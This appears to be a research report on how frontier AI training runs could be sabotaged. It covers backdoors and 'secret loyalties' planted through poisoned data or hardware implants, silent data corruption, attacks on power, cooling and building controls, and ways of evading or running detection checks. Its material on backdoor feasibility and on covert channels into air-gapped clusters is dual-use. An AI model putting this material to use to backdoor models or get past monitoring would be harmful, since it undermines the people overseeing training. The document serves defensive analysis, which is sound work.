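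The closest published experiment to an implant that alters arithmetic during training is *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and simulated faults in them during half of the training examples of one chosen digit. In their main tests, the finished networks read ordinary digits as accurately as networks trained without faults. But the researchers could construct strange images that a network mistook for the chosen digit. These images worked 60 to 100% of the time when the faults had affected at least 25 neurons.

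Breier and colleagues' attacker had to see which digit the network was training on, and later had to recover some of the trained weights to construct the images. Seeing what the network is training on would be very hard with a language model, because one batch mixes many documents on different subjects. A network card forwards blocks of gradients, and a GPU multiplies blocks of numbers. An implant in either could not determine from a block which document it came from or which idea it concerns.

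An attacker couldn't learn which weights to change by studying a similar model in advance or by knowing the target model's full design. Training starts from random weights, and neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing what the network does. The weights that come to represent an idea in one run may therefore represent something unrelated in the next.

Even finding a particular weight would be difficult. Its location depends on how the training software divides the model among devices, and engineers change that software often. An implant designed two years earlier might alter the wrong numbers or find nothing that matched its instructions. The air gap would prevent the attacker from learning of the mistake or correcting it.

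This knowledge problem barely hinders an attacker pursuing the three easier goals, which only require choosing the size and timing of errors or delays. It is a bigger obstacle to planting a backdoor, because the errors must teach the model to link a particular trigger to a particular response.

### Stolen code, insiders and altered data

An attacker who stole the training code before the company isolated the cluster could use it to help the implant locate parts of the model, at least until the engineers changed the code. fast16's makers apparently had the same difficulty when their victims changed software versions. The attacker also couldn't learn from the code what individual weights will come to mean in a run that hasn't started. Stealing an earlier version of the model would be more useful if the company then continued training from it, because the attacker could prepare a change in advance,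 as Ersoy and colleagues did.

An insider could report software changes or bring in new instructions, but one who can edit the training data or the weights doesn't need an implant. Banerjee and Aarne note that most data for the later stages of training is private, so attackers generally need inside access to poison it, and they suspect that companies check it less carefully than public text. They also worry that someone could replace the whole model with a poisoned one, and they recommend signed checkpoints to guard against this.

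Altering the data is the best way around the knowledge problem. A poisoned document contains the trigger and the response in a form that any language model can learn, and training determines which weights change. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data or how the company would train it. The attack can also require little text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, very roughly two megabytes of ordinary text.

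An implant in a storage server or a data processing unit might replace some text on its way to the accelerators. This would happen after the company had filtered the data, and the stored copy would stay clean. The implant would still have to recognise the data and replace it in the right format. Companies often store training text as token numbers, which depend on the model's vocabulary. A drive that receives only encrypted data can't make a meaningful replacement. Operators could also compare what reached the accelerators with the stored original.

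Even then, the attacker would have to prefer this to posting poisoned text online and hoping the company collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call that approach "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control what passes the filters. An implant would be worth the extra trouble if the filters were good or the attacker wanted to poison private data. No published experiment has used altered storage hardware to plant a backdoor this way, but doing so seems more plausible than planting one by changing gradients.

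### Which goals have experimental support

| Goal | Best evidence | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Crash the run | Known ways to switch off servers and stop GPUs, and Blanchard and colleagues' proof | Very little |
| Slow the run | Shumailov and colleagues set back small models by reordering data | Whether the operators of a frontier run would mistake long delays for ordinary trouble |
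| Degrade the model | Shumailov and colleagues, and Baruch and colleagues, damaged small models | Whether the damage would last in a frontier model without anyone noticing |
| Plant a simple backdoor | Strong for poisoned text; Ersoy and colleagues did it from one stage of a known model | Whether an implant could do it in a model that its maker had never seen |
| Plant a lasting loyalty | Limited to fine-tuning by researchers who controlled the data | Whether an implant could do it at all |

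The evidence on secret loyalties comes from experiments such as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to favour one politician under certain conditions. Because its loyalty depends on those conditions, the model is closer to one with a backdoor than to one that secretly works for its master in every situation. The researchers also chose the training examples, which an implant's maker could not do.

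Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether even poisoning pretraining data could give a model a sophisticated loyalty, which may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. They think the same poisoning methods might produce simple biases in today's models and scheming in more capable ones. If so, loyalties could become easier to plant as models improve, even without better implants.

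## Records of accidental hardware faults in large training runs

AI companies regularly train large models on hardware with accidental faults. Their records are the best available evidence of how much disturbance a training run can tolerate and how quickly operators find the cause.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Most hardware failures are obvious because the machine stops or reports an error. In silent data corruption, the hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Chips usually protect stored data and network traffic with extra check bits, but much of the circuitry that does arithmetic lacks this protection, so a defective multiplier can return a wrong number without being detected.

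Google and Meta (then Facebook) drew attention to silent hardware errors in 2021. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* that Google was finding a few unreliable processor cores in every several thousand machines, which the manufacturers' tests had missed. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) described Meta's tests for silent errors on hundreds of thousands of machines in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, and warned that such errors could take engineers months to debug.

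It took companies of that size to notice the defects. If three machines in 5,000 have a defective core, someone with ten machines has about a 0.6% chance of owning one, and would probably blame the software for any odd result. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that heavy training workloads can bring out defects that would pass the manufacturer's stress tests.

### What interrupts a frontier run

Meta published an unusually detailed record of its Llama 3 training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run stopped 466 times during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected and 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs.

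| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 | 155 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 48 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 42 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 37, including other numerical errors |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 30 |
| Devices on the server's internal bus (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 |
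| Everything else | 69 | 158 |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

The Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

Numerical errors took much more work to trace. Meta's engineers traced the 37 cases in the later run to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those weights and then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

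In the later run, a firmware bug also stopped some solid-state drives from writing any more data, an effect that a firmware attack on availability could cause deliberately. Meta's software detected the affected servers and removed them from the run.

With so many failures, an implant could add a few without anyone suspecting sabotage. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 560 a week. If failures are independent, chance alone would typically move the weekly total up or down by about 24. An implant that caused 24 extra failures a week would barely change the total. But at ten minutes per recovery, those failures would waste only four hours, about 2% of the week. Meta's newer recovery method shortens each stall to three minutes, which would reduce the loss to just over an hour.

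An implant that caused much greater delays would make the cluster look unreliable, even if nobody suspected an attack. Operators would also notice if the same server kept failing. Slowing one GPU might do more harm, because thousands of others may have to wait for it. Meta's engineers found slow GPUs hard to detect at first, but built tools that usually let them identify the slow ones after checking a few suspects.

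### The same model on faulty and healthy machines

These records don't show what undetected errors do to a model. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing silent errors. Some had been healthy when they entered service and became faulty during training.

The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained identical models on both, using the same data and settings. They fixed the order of every operation, so two healthy servers gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from the fault. They then made three comparisons:

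1. **Parts of the model.** They compared the outputs of each part and replaced wrong values with correct ones before continuing, so errors could not build up.
2. **Single steps.** They compared the gradients after each step, then reset the faulty server's weights to the healthy server's.
3. **Whole training runs.** They let the errors accumulate.

The faults varied widely. Three servers made no errors in the first comparison, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large or too small. Even so, the errors in the gradient were small. The highest relative error measured on any server was 5.1%, calculated as the length of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients divided by the length of the correct gradient.

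When Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate while training models from scratch, the loss stayed almost identical to the loss on healthy servers, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy servers. The drift rate was similar on most of the faulty servers, although some made far more errors than others. The researchers concluded that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the optimization problem determines how far the paths separate.

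The different paths mostly led to equally good models. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion weights on six sets of questions. On one set of mathematics questions, fine-tuning on a faulty server instead of a healthy one changed up to 42% of the answers. Reshuffling the training data on a healthy server changed 57%. Accuracy was about the same in each case.

On one server, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question in one test set wrong. Similar jumps on other servers came earlier, and training recovered from them.

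Ma and colleagues used one server at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how a fault spreads through a large cluster. Each model trained entirely on faulty hardware, which probably exaggerates the effect of one bad server among thousands. But their runs from scratch may have been too short, or their models too small, to produce the sudden jumps in loss that companies see. Their sample also excludes any server whose faults the cloud provider's tests missed.

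### Detecting and repeating bad steps

Companies have responded by checking for errors during training. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. It made training fully repeatable so that engineers could rerun a step and compare the results, and it scanned idle machines for faults.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google automatically repeated suspicious training steps and compared checksums (short numerical summaries of the results) from each accelerator. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one confirmed bad step in 6,700. This let Google identify a faulty accelerator within minutes, where it had often needed many hours before.

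This method only repeats steps that already look suspicious. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, tested a system called AEGIS that checks the calculations themselves. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training:

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of the finished product, and the right side reaches the same totals without using that product. For n-by-n matrices, the full multiplication takes about n³ steps and the check only about n². If the totals differ by more than rounding would explain, AEGIS repeats the suspicious part while the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares values that the training software already computes twice to save memory.

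ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours of its own training. The system slowed training by 0.86% and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate from 2023. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure, so Meta's count of six for Llama 3 may be too low.

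Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable for catching real faults. Lei and colleagues later made them work by calculating them before the GPU rounded its results to a less precise format, since rounding could hide errors.

The faults were hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every diagnostic test after a restart, then failed again a month later. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, while AEGIS caught all eight. That comparison favours AEGIS because all eight machines had already passed ordinary screening.

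Other groups have tested protections by adding artificial errors to small models. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that repeating the latest step whenever an update looked harmful largely prevented damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated checks on the most sensitive calculations. This kept training close to normal while slowing it by 1.65 to 6.76%.

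Operators often replace machines before they know what is wrong with them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a case in which software narrowed the cause of a stalled job to six machines, removed them all and restarted the job on spares. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. This policy also works against implants, because operators can remove a misbehaving machine without proving sabotage, but it fails if the spares carry the same implant. Some machines also return to service after repair, as Ma and colleagues' faulty servers were due to, and a technician who replaces a bad chip might leave altered firmware elsewhere in the server.

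These systems also look for faults that behave like accidents. An implant that made the same change every time could pass a check that repeats a calculation on the same GPU, so a security check would have to repeat it on different hardware. These systems could also miss an altered network card. AEGIS found no errors caused by communication, which Lei and colleagues attribute to error checking on network links, but that checking would not stop an altered card.

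### Anthropic's month of degraded answers

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. They were mistakes in software and settings, not faulty chips, and they affected finished models rather than training runs. But they show how long a company can take to recognise intermittent damage to a model's output.

*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and that another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from August 26 to September 5. The first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

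Anthropic explained its delay in finding the bugs in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still give a correct final answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs produced different symptoms on each. Some users had repeated trouble while others had none, because the system tended to send each user's requests to the same servers. One bug, in the compiler that translates software into instructions for the chip, appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes.

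Users could tell that the bugs had made Claude worse because they had used it before. Operators of an air-gapped training cluster would have no such users. Even when users complain, engineers may need weeks to find the cause. In 2026 Anthropic took six weeks to resolve complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, and traced them to three overlapping product changes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

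### How far accidents can stand in for sabotage

The fault records are most useful for judging attempts to stop or slow a run, because a deliberate crash delays the run as long as an accidental one. They are less useful for judging attempts to degrade a model. The errors that Ma and colleagues measured usually did little harm, so an attacker who added only random noise would probably need much larger errors, which operators are more likely to notice.

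An attacker could do more damage than accidental errors do by choosing where the errors occur. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the attention calculations, which set how much weight a model gives each word, caused lasting changes in training, while errors elsewhere in the same pass often did not. Accidental errors are not completely random. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes patterns in the errors caused by simulated faults in a data-center GPU, including several bits flipping at once and related errors in calculations that the GPU runs together. Experiments that flip single bits at random may therefore misjudge even the damage from accidental faults.

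The records provide almost no evidence about planting a backdoor, because that requires pushing the weights in a particular direction. If a model has d weights and an error in a random direction is ε times as long as the gradient, the error's component along any one chosen direction is typically about ε/√d times the gradient's length. For a model with a billion weights and the 5.1% error from Ma and colleagues' worst server, that is about 0.0000016. An attacker who knew which direction to choose and could aim an error of the same size along it would push about 30,000 times harder in that direction.

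Checks that work well against accidental faults could miss errors that an attacker places deliberately. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) showed that some arrangements of errors leave ordinary checksums unchanged, and a defective chip is unlikely to produce one of these arrangements by chance.

Operators also cannot assume that every fault in these records was an accident. During ByteDance's use of AEGIS, one GPU set off six warnings in a month, and existing diagnostic tools could not reproduce the problem. A hidden defect is by far the most likely explanation, but an implant that acted only occasionally could leave the same record.

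## Incidents and tests involving power, cooling and building controls

An attacker could stop a training run without touching the servers by disrupting their power or cooling. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators can draw well over 100 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it depends on electrical and cooling equipment that has its own computers. The air gap around the servers may not cover those computers. If it doesn't, an attacker could disrupt the equipment from outside, at a chosen time, without an implant in the cluster.

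### How power and cooling reach the chips

Electricity typically passes through five stages on its way to a chip:

1. A substation takes power from the grid and lowers its voltage.
2. Switchgear sends the power to different parts of the building, and switches to generators if the grid fails.
3. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the servers from batteries until the generators start, usually for a few minutes at most.
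4. Power distribution units divide the power among the racks.
5. Power supplies and voltage regulators in each server reduce it to the roughly one volt that a chip needs.

In most new AI clusters, liquid carries heat away from metal plates attached to the chips. A coolant distribution unit passes that heat to a second water loop, which takes it to chillers or cooling towers.

Operators have little time to react if the second loop stops. Suppose a rack gives off 120 kilowatts and its own loop holds 50 kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram of water by 1°C takes 4.18 kilojoules, so the water would warm by 120/(50 × 4.18), or about 0.57°C, every second, and by 30°C in under a minute. Chips slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure usually causes an outage before it destroys anything.

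A building management system controls a facility's cooling, power, fire suppression and doors over a network. Its sensors report temperatures and pressures to small industrial controllers, which open valves and set pump speeds. Staff watch the readings and change the settings from a central workstation. Many of the devices communicate through BACnet or Modbus, old protocols that often lack authentication. A controller that uses them will generally carry out any valid command it receives over its network, whoever sent it.

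### Why the controls may stay connected

Many data center operators rely on manufacturers and contractors to maintain their power, cooling and building controls. Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* reports that these firms often have remote access for diagnostics and updates, without strong password rules. In a leased building, the landlord may also run the power and cooling for several tenants. Even if an AI cluster is air-gapped, a contractor in another city could still change the temperature of its cooling water. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard leaves open how far the most secure sites should isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression.

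In *Data Center Exposures and the Pathways Putting Data Center Assets at Risk* (2026), the security company Claroty examined data on more than 750,000 devices and found that data center equipment is rarely connected directly to the internet. But 18% of about 174,000 infrastructure devices were at most one hop from a system with risky outbound connections, so an attacker who took over that system could try to reach them next. The share was 41% for power distribution units and 32% for cooling equipment. Among building management systems, 88% used insecure protocols and 40% had outdated firmware.

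Claroty sells protection for this kind of equipment, and being one hop away doesn't mean an attack would succeed. The figures also cover data centers in general, and an AI company worried about foreign states may do better. Still, the figures suggest that operators can't assume their building controls are isolated just because nobody connected them to the internet on purpose.

Security writers often illustrate the danger with the 2013 theft of 40 million customers' card details from Target, an American retailer. According to *Hackers Don’t Need Your Passwords. They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026), the attackers got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor that monitored Target's equipment remotely. The contractor said at the time that its connection was only for billing, contracts and project management. The attackers wanted card data and did not tamper with the refrigerators,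 so the case is better evidence about weak separation between networks than about sabotage of cooling.

An air-gapped cluster could have the same weakness if its network is connected to the building's. Liquid-cooled racks need to send leak and temperature readings to the building's controls, and an ordinary two-way link would breach the air gap. Operators can avoid that with hardware that passes data in only one direction.

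### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, US agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. China denies involvement. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the agencies assessed with high confidence that the group was preparing for sabotage. It stole passwords and studied its victims' networks but did little else, which would be unusual for espionage. It had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

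The agencies had seen the group try manufacturers' default passwords on industrial controls. They warned that the group could use its access to manipulate the heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms, and that in some cases it could also have reached security cameras. In one confirmed case, the group had entered one control system and was in a position to enter a second.

The agencies gave interference with server-room cooling as an example of what the group could do, but they did not report that it had done this, and they named no AI data center. Because the agencies had investigated the break-ins themselves, the advisory is still strong evidence that a state prepares access to physical controls years before it might use them. The group mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' computers. It did not need altered hardware, so checking devices for implants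 would not have found it.

CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* reports that Volt Typhoon spent nearly a year in the control network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, collecting operating procedures and information about the layout of the grid. An AI company that protected its own building perfectly could still lose power through an attack on a utility like this one.

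Volt Typhoon was still attacking US utilities through 2025, according to a February 2026 study by Dragos, a company that protects industrial controls. The Record covered the study in *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos's chief executive said investigators would never find some of the compromised sites. According to Dragos, a second group had been breaking into utilities and handing the access to Volt Typhoon.

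Attackers also target the controllers themselves. In August 2026, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned of possible downtime and equipment damage from attacks on Siemens controllers, the product family that Stuxnet sabotaged. According to an NSA press release (2026), the attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The targeted sectors included commercial facilities, but the release did not mention data centers. Claroty's *The Physical Cost of Digital Attacks on Healthcare OT* (2026) describes a series of attacks on refrigeration controllers, including one at a French blood bank.

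### Undocumented radios in power equipment

Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* (May 2025) concerned the hardware itself, rather than stolen access as in the Volt Typhoon case. It cited two people who said that US experts had found communication devices in Chinese inverters that were not listed in the product documents. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. One of the two people said that investigators had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese batteries. Utilities normally put a firewall between an inverter and its manufacturer, and a hidden radio could bypass it.

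Reuters' sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do, but that the undocumented functions might not be malicious. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of stretching the idea of national security to smear China's achievements.

pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) could not verify the story. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo". That criticism seems fair. As with the alleged Supermicro chips, nobody has publicly shown an example. A manufacturer might also fit one radio module to every model and forget to list it, so even a confirmed radio would not prove sabotage.

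The risk of remote shutdown is better supported than the claim about hidden radios. Reuters also reported that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Ordinary remote access would be enough to disable them. According to the German broadcaster DW, nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a grid in Europe.

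Governments restricted inverters without waiting for public proof. The EU stopped funding solar and storage projects that use Chinese inverters, and in July Norman (2026) reported in *SolarPower Europe* that the solar industry found the rules unclear. In September the European Commission refused to delay the phase-out, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). A later draft may target individual high-risk suppliers instead of whole countries (*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers*, 2026). In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission introduced its own inverter ban, and analysts discussed its effects on the solar industry with Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *How will the FCC inverter ban impact the US solar industry*. These rules show official concern, but they don't make the 2025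 claim more likely to be true.

A UPS contains an inverter too, and a data center may have thousands of battery cabinets. If one cabinet contained a cellular radio, an attacker could send it commands even after the operator unplugged every network cable. Shielding might block the signal, but operators usually shield the computer room rather than the battery room.

### Tests of backup power and cooling controllers

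CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* reports that attackers have broken into UPSs, often through unchanged default passwords. It adds that manufacturers have given UPSs internet features, and that owners routinely connect them to networks for monitoring, maintenance or convenience.

In March 2022 the security company Armis disclosed three flaws in UPSs from APC, one of the largest makers. Armis found that some models did not properly check whether new firmware was genuine, so an attacker could install an altered version. In a demonstration, its researchers remotely made a UPS emit smoke. This is the clearest public evidence that an implant in backup power equipment could damage the equipment as well as switch it off.

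At the DEF CON conference in 2023, Trellix, another security company, presented nine flaws across two products: software for managing a data center's power equipment and a remotely controlled power distribution unit. Attackers could have used the flaws to cut power to the connected servers.

In June 2026, Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* reported two critical flaws in the cards that connect Vertiv's UPSs to a network. Together they let an attacker skip the login and run code on the card. Claroty also found a chain of flaws in the Trane Tracer SC+, a widely used cooling controller, that could give an attacker full control without a password. Both manufacturers fixed the flaws before publication. SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* quotes Claroty's list of what a cooling failure could cause, all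 of which would harm availability: servers shutting down, damaged hardware and lost service.

A UPS flaw matters more at some sites than at others. A training run can resume from a checkpoint, so some operators save money on backup power. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the GPUs at its new AI site in Atlanta had no UPSs or on-site generators because the local grid was reliable. An attacker could not use a UPS to stop those GPUs, but an attack on the grid would stop them more easily than it would stop GPUs with backup power.

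### Faults caused through a server's voltage

The last stages of the power chain are inside the server, where an attacker may be able to do more than switch equipment off. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) studied server boards whose BMC could control the main processor's voltage regulator. Earlier audits had shown that attackers could take over BMCs like these.

Too little voltage made the processor calculate wrongly. Chen and Oswald ran 253 tests in about nine hours while the processor produced digital signatures in a protected area of the chip. Faults occurred in 194 tests, and 66 of the faulty signatures revealed the secret key. Too much voltage destroyed the processor within seconds. Chen and Oswald destroyed a second, identical processor the same way, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

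On a board from another manufacturer, they switched off the voltage regulator. Restarting the server remotely did not help, and someone had to disconnect its power by hand. Doing this for one server is a minor nuisance, but doing it for 10,000 might take staff days.

*PMFault* is the best evidence that a power control can harm integrity as well as availability, but it has limits that matter for AI training. Chen and Oswald attacked an older generation of Supermicro boards and found that the next generation blocked the attack. They tested ordinary processors, not accelerators, which have their own voltage regulators. The attacker also could not control which errors occurred. Almost any error in a signature can expose a key, but planting a backdoor requires particular errors.

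### The Daejeon fire and the CME outage

No attacker is publicly known to have stopped an AI cluster through its power or cooling, so accidents at other data centers are the best guide to the possible harm.

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries. The fire and the precautionary shutdown that followed took more than 600 government systems offline, and most were still down two weeks later. The fire also destroyed an online store of civil servants' files, which held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup.

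Two months later, a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago stopped trading on CME Group's futures exchanges for more than ten hours. CyrusOne, which owned the building, later said that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers in freezing weather. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because the company first expected a short outage.

A saboteur might cause more damage than these accidents did by attacking several systems at once or disabling the alarms. But an attacker working only through software would struggle to cause as much damage as the Daejeon fire, because batteries have physical protections and fire crews respond.

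For an AI company, the lost files matter as much as the outage, because a fire that destroys the cluster can also destroy any checkpoints stored with it. Copying checkpoints to another site prevents this, but an air-gapped operator has to send each copy out of the building, on an encrypted drive or over an encrypted link, which creates an exit path for data. Keeping fewer copies to protect the model from theft makes it easier to destroy.

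### What an outage costs

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, or $200,000 an hour in all. An idle day costs $4.8 million. An outage also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, and restarting takes time. If an outage lasts D hours, the cluster saves a checkpoint every c hours and a restart takes r hours, the average cost is

$200,000 × (D + c/2 + r).

The table assumes that the cluster saves a checkpoint every half hour and takes half an hour to restart.

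| Outage | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary power cut | Almost nothing | $150,000 |
| Cooling failure about as long as CME's | 10 hours | $2.2 million |
| One idle day | 24 hours | $4.95 million |
| Long repair after a fire | 2 weeks | $67 million |

Checkpoints limit the value of lost training to $50,000 on average, so nearly all the cost of a long outage is idle time. They help less against repeated attacks. One momentary power cut a day would waste about 3% of the cluster's time, and operators would soon look for the cause.

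A small change in cooling would be harder to notice. Meta reported that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% over the day because midday heat slowed the GPUs. An attacker who made the cooling water slightly too warm might cause a similar slowdown, which the company might attribute to the weather. A 2% slowdown would cost the company $96,000 a day, or about $35 million a year.

These sums leave out damaged hardware, which could take months to replace, and the value of a delay to a rival, which may be far more than the rental price of the accelerators. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that lost compute time also complicates decisions about containing an attack. Managers who must give up $4.8 million a day to investigate a suspicious controller may decide to keep training.

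### Power swings from synchronised training

A cluster can also disturb its own power supply. In each training step, all the accelerators use much less power while they wait for the network to combine their gradients. If 100,000 accelerators each drop by 500 watts, the cluster's demand falls by 50 megawatts and rises again moments later. Meta's Llama 3 paper reported that sudden swings in power demand of tens of megawatts stretched the limits of the grid.

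The frequency of these swings matters as well as their size. Groups of generators on a large grid naturally oscillate against one another at roughly 0.1 to 1 hertz, and a load that varies at the same frequency can amplify this oscillation. A two-second training step repeats at 0.5 hertz, within that range. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA considered reducing the swings by giving waiting GPUs extra work, smoothing power use within the GPUs, and adding batteries. They favoured combining these methods because each has drawbacks, such as wasted energy.

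Data centers can also disturb the grid by disconnecting. In July 2024, a faulty transmission line in Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, and data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected almost at once. Grid operators had to reduce generation to keep the system stable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation traced the disconnection to the data centers' own protective equipment. Many UPSs switch to backup power after several dips in a row and stay on it until someone resets them.

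Both problems arose without an attacker. An attacker could in theory cause them deliberately, using an implant that disabled power smoothing or altered firmware that made many UPSs disconnect together. No one has published an experiment that tried this on a working cluster. If it worked, most likely protective equipment would shut the cluster down or the utility would demand that it use less power.

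### Stopping a run or changing a model

Attacks through power, cooling and building controls mainly threaten availability, because chillers and UPSs don't handle gradients, weights or training data. Unstable voltage might cause calculation errors, but random errors like those on the faulty servers Ma and colleagues studied usually do little harm. Cutting the power while the cluster saves a checkpoint could ruin that checkpoint, but operators normally keep earlier ones.

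An attacker could use building controls to send commands to an implant already inside the cluster. Mirsky, Guri and Elovici showed in *HVACKer* (2017) that an internet-connected air conditioner could send commands to infected computers on an air-gapped network by changing the room temperature in a pattern that the computers' sensors detected. The channel is slow, but it could carry a short command to start sabotage. Liquid cooling might weaken or strengthen the signal, and nobody seems to have tested the channel in an AI data center.

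Power meters might carry information out of the cluster. If an implant varied a server's power use, an attacker with access to the building's meters might see the pattern from outside. A meter read once per second could carry at most about one bit per second if each reading only distinguished high from low.

The building management system may also control the doors, so an attacker who compromises it could let in an intruder to alter hardware or plug in a drive. That would be a much more direct way to tamper with a model than interfering with the cooling.

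## Tests of inspection, attestation and recomputation

An operator can look for signs of an implant in the hardware, the firmware or the results of training. Researchers have tested each approach, but mostly on devices and models much simpler than those in a frontier cluster.

### Imaging a few chips or screening many

The surest way to find an added circuit is to open the chip, photograph it layer by layer and compare the photographs with the original design. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can take days or weeks per device. It also usually destroys the chip, so buyers apply it only to small samples.

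A small sample will probably miss a rare implant. Suppose one board in a thousand carries an altered chip, and an AI company that bought 5,000 boards destroys 50 of them for imaging. The chance that at least one of the 50 is altered is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Imaging works much better when a factory has altered every unit, because any chip then shows the change. But the analyst needs a trustworthy design to compare the chip with, and NVIDIA doesn't give its customers the designs of its GPUs.

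Ordinary acceptance tests are fast enough to run on every device, but they only check that the device gives the right outputs. Thummala and colleagues tried a method that goes further by looking for signs of malicious code in a chip's power use. They measured a microcontroller, a small chip of the kind that manages sensors and motors, while it encrypted data. A neural network learned the normal pattern from 1,600 measurements of clean firmware, and the researchers used another 400 to set the alarm threshold so that 1% of clean measurements would trigger it.

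They then loaded firmware with four malicious changes. The detector flagged 93.2% of the measurements, or 97.1% when they allowed 5% false alarms. They also tested each change separately, with 1% false alarms:

| Malicious change | Measurements flagged |
|---|---|
| Extra computation for certain inputs | 100% |
| An added delay | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in each output | 52.6% |
| A hidden command that the test never used | 0% |

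The detector missed the hidden command because the command's code never ran during the test. An implant that stayed inactive until a training run started would escape detection for the same reason.

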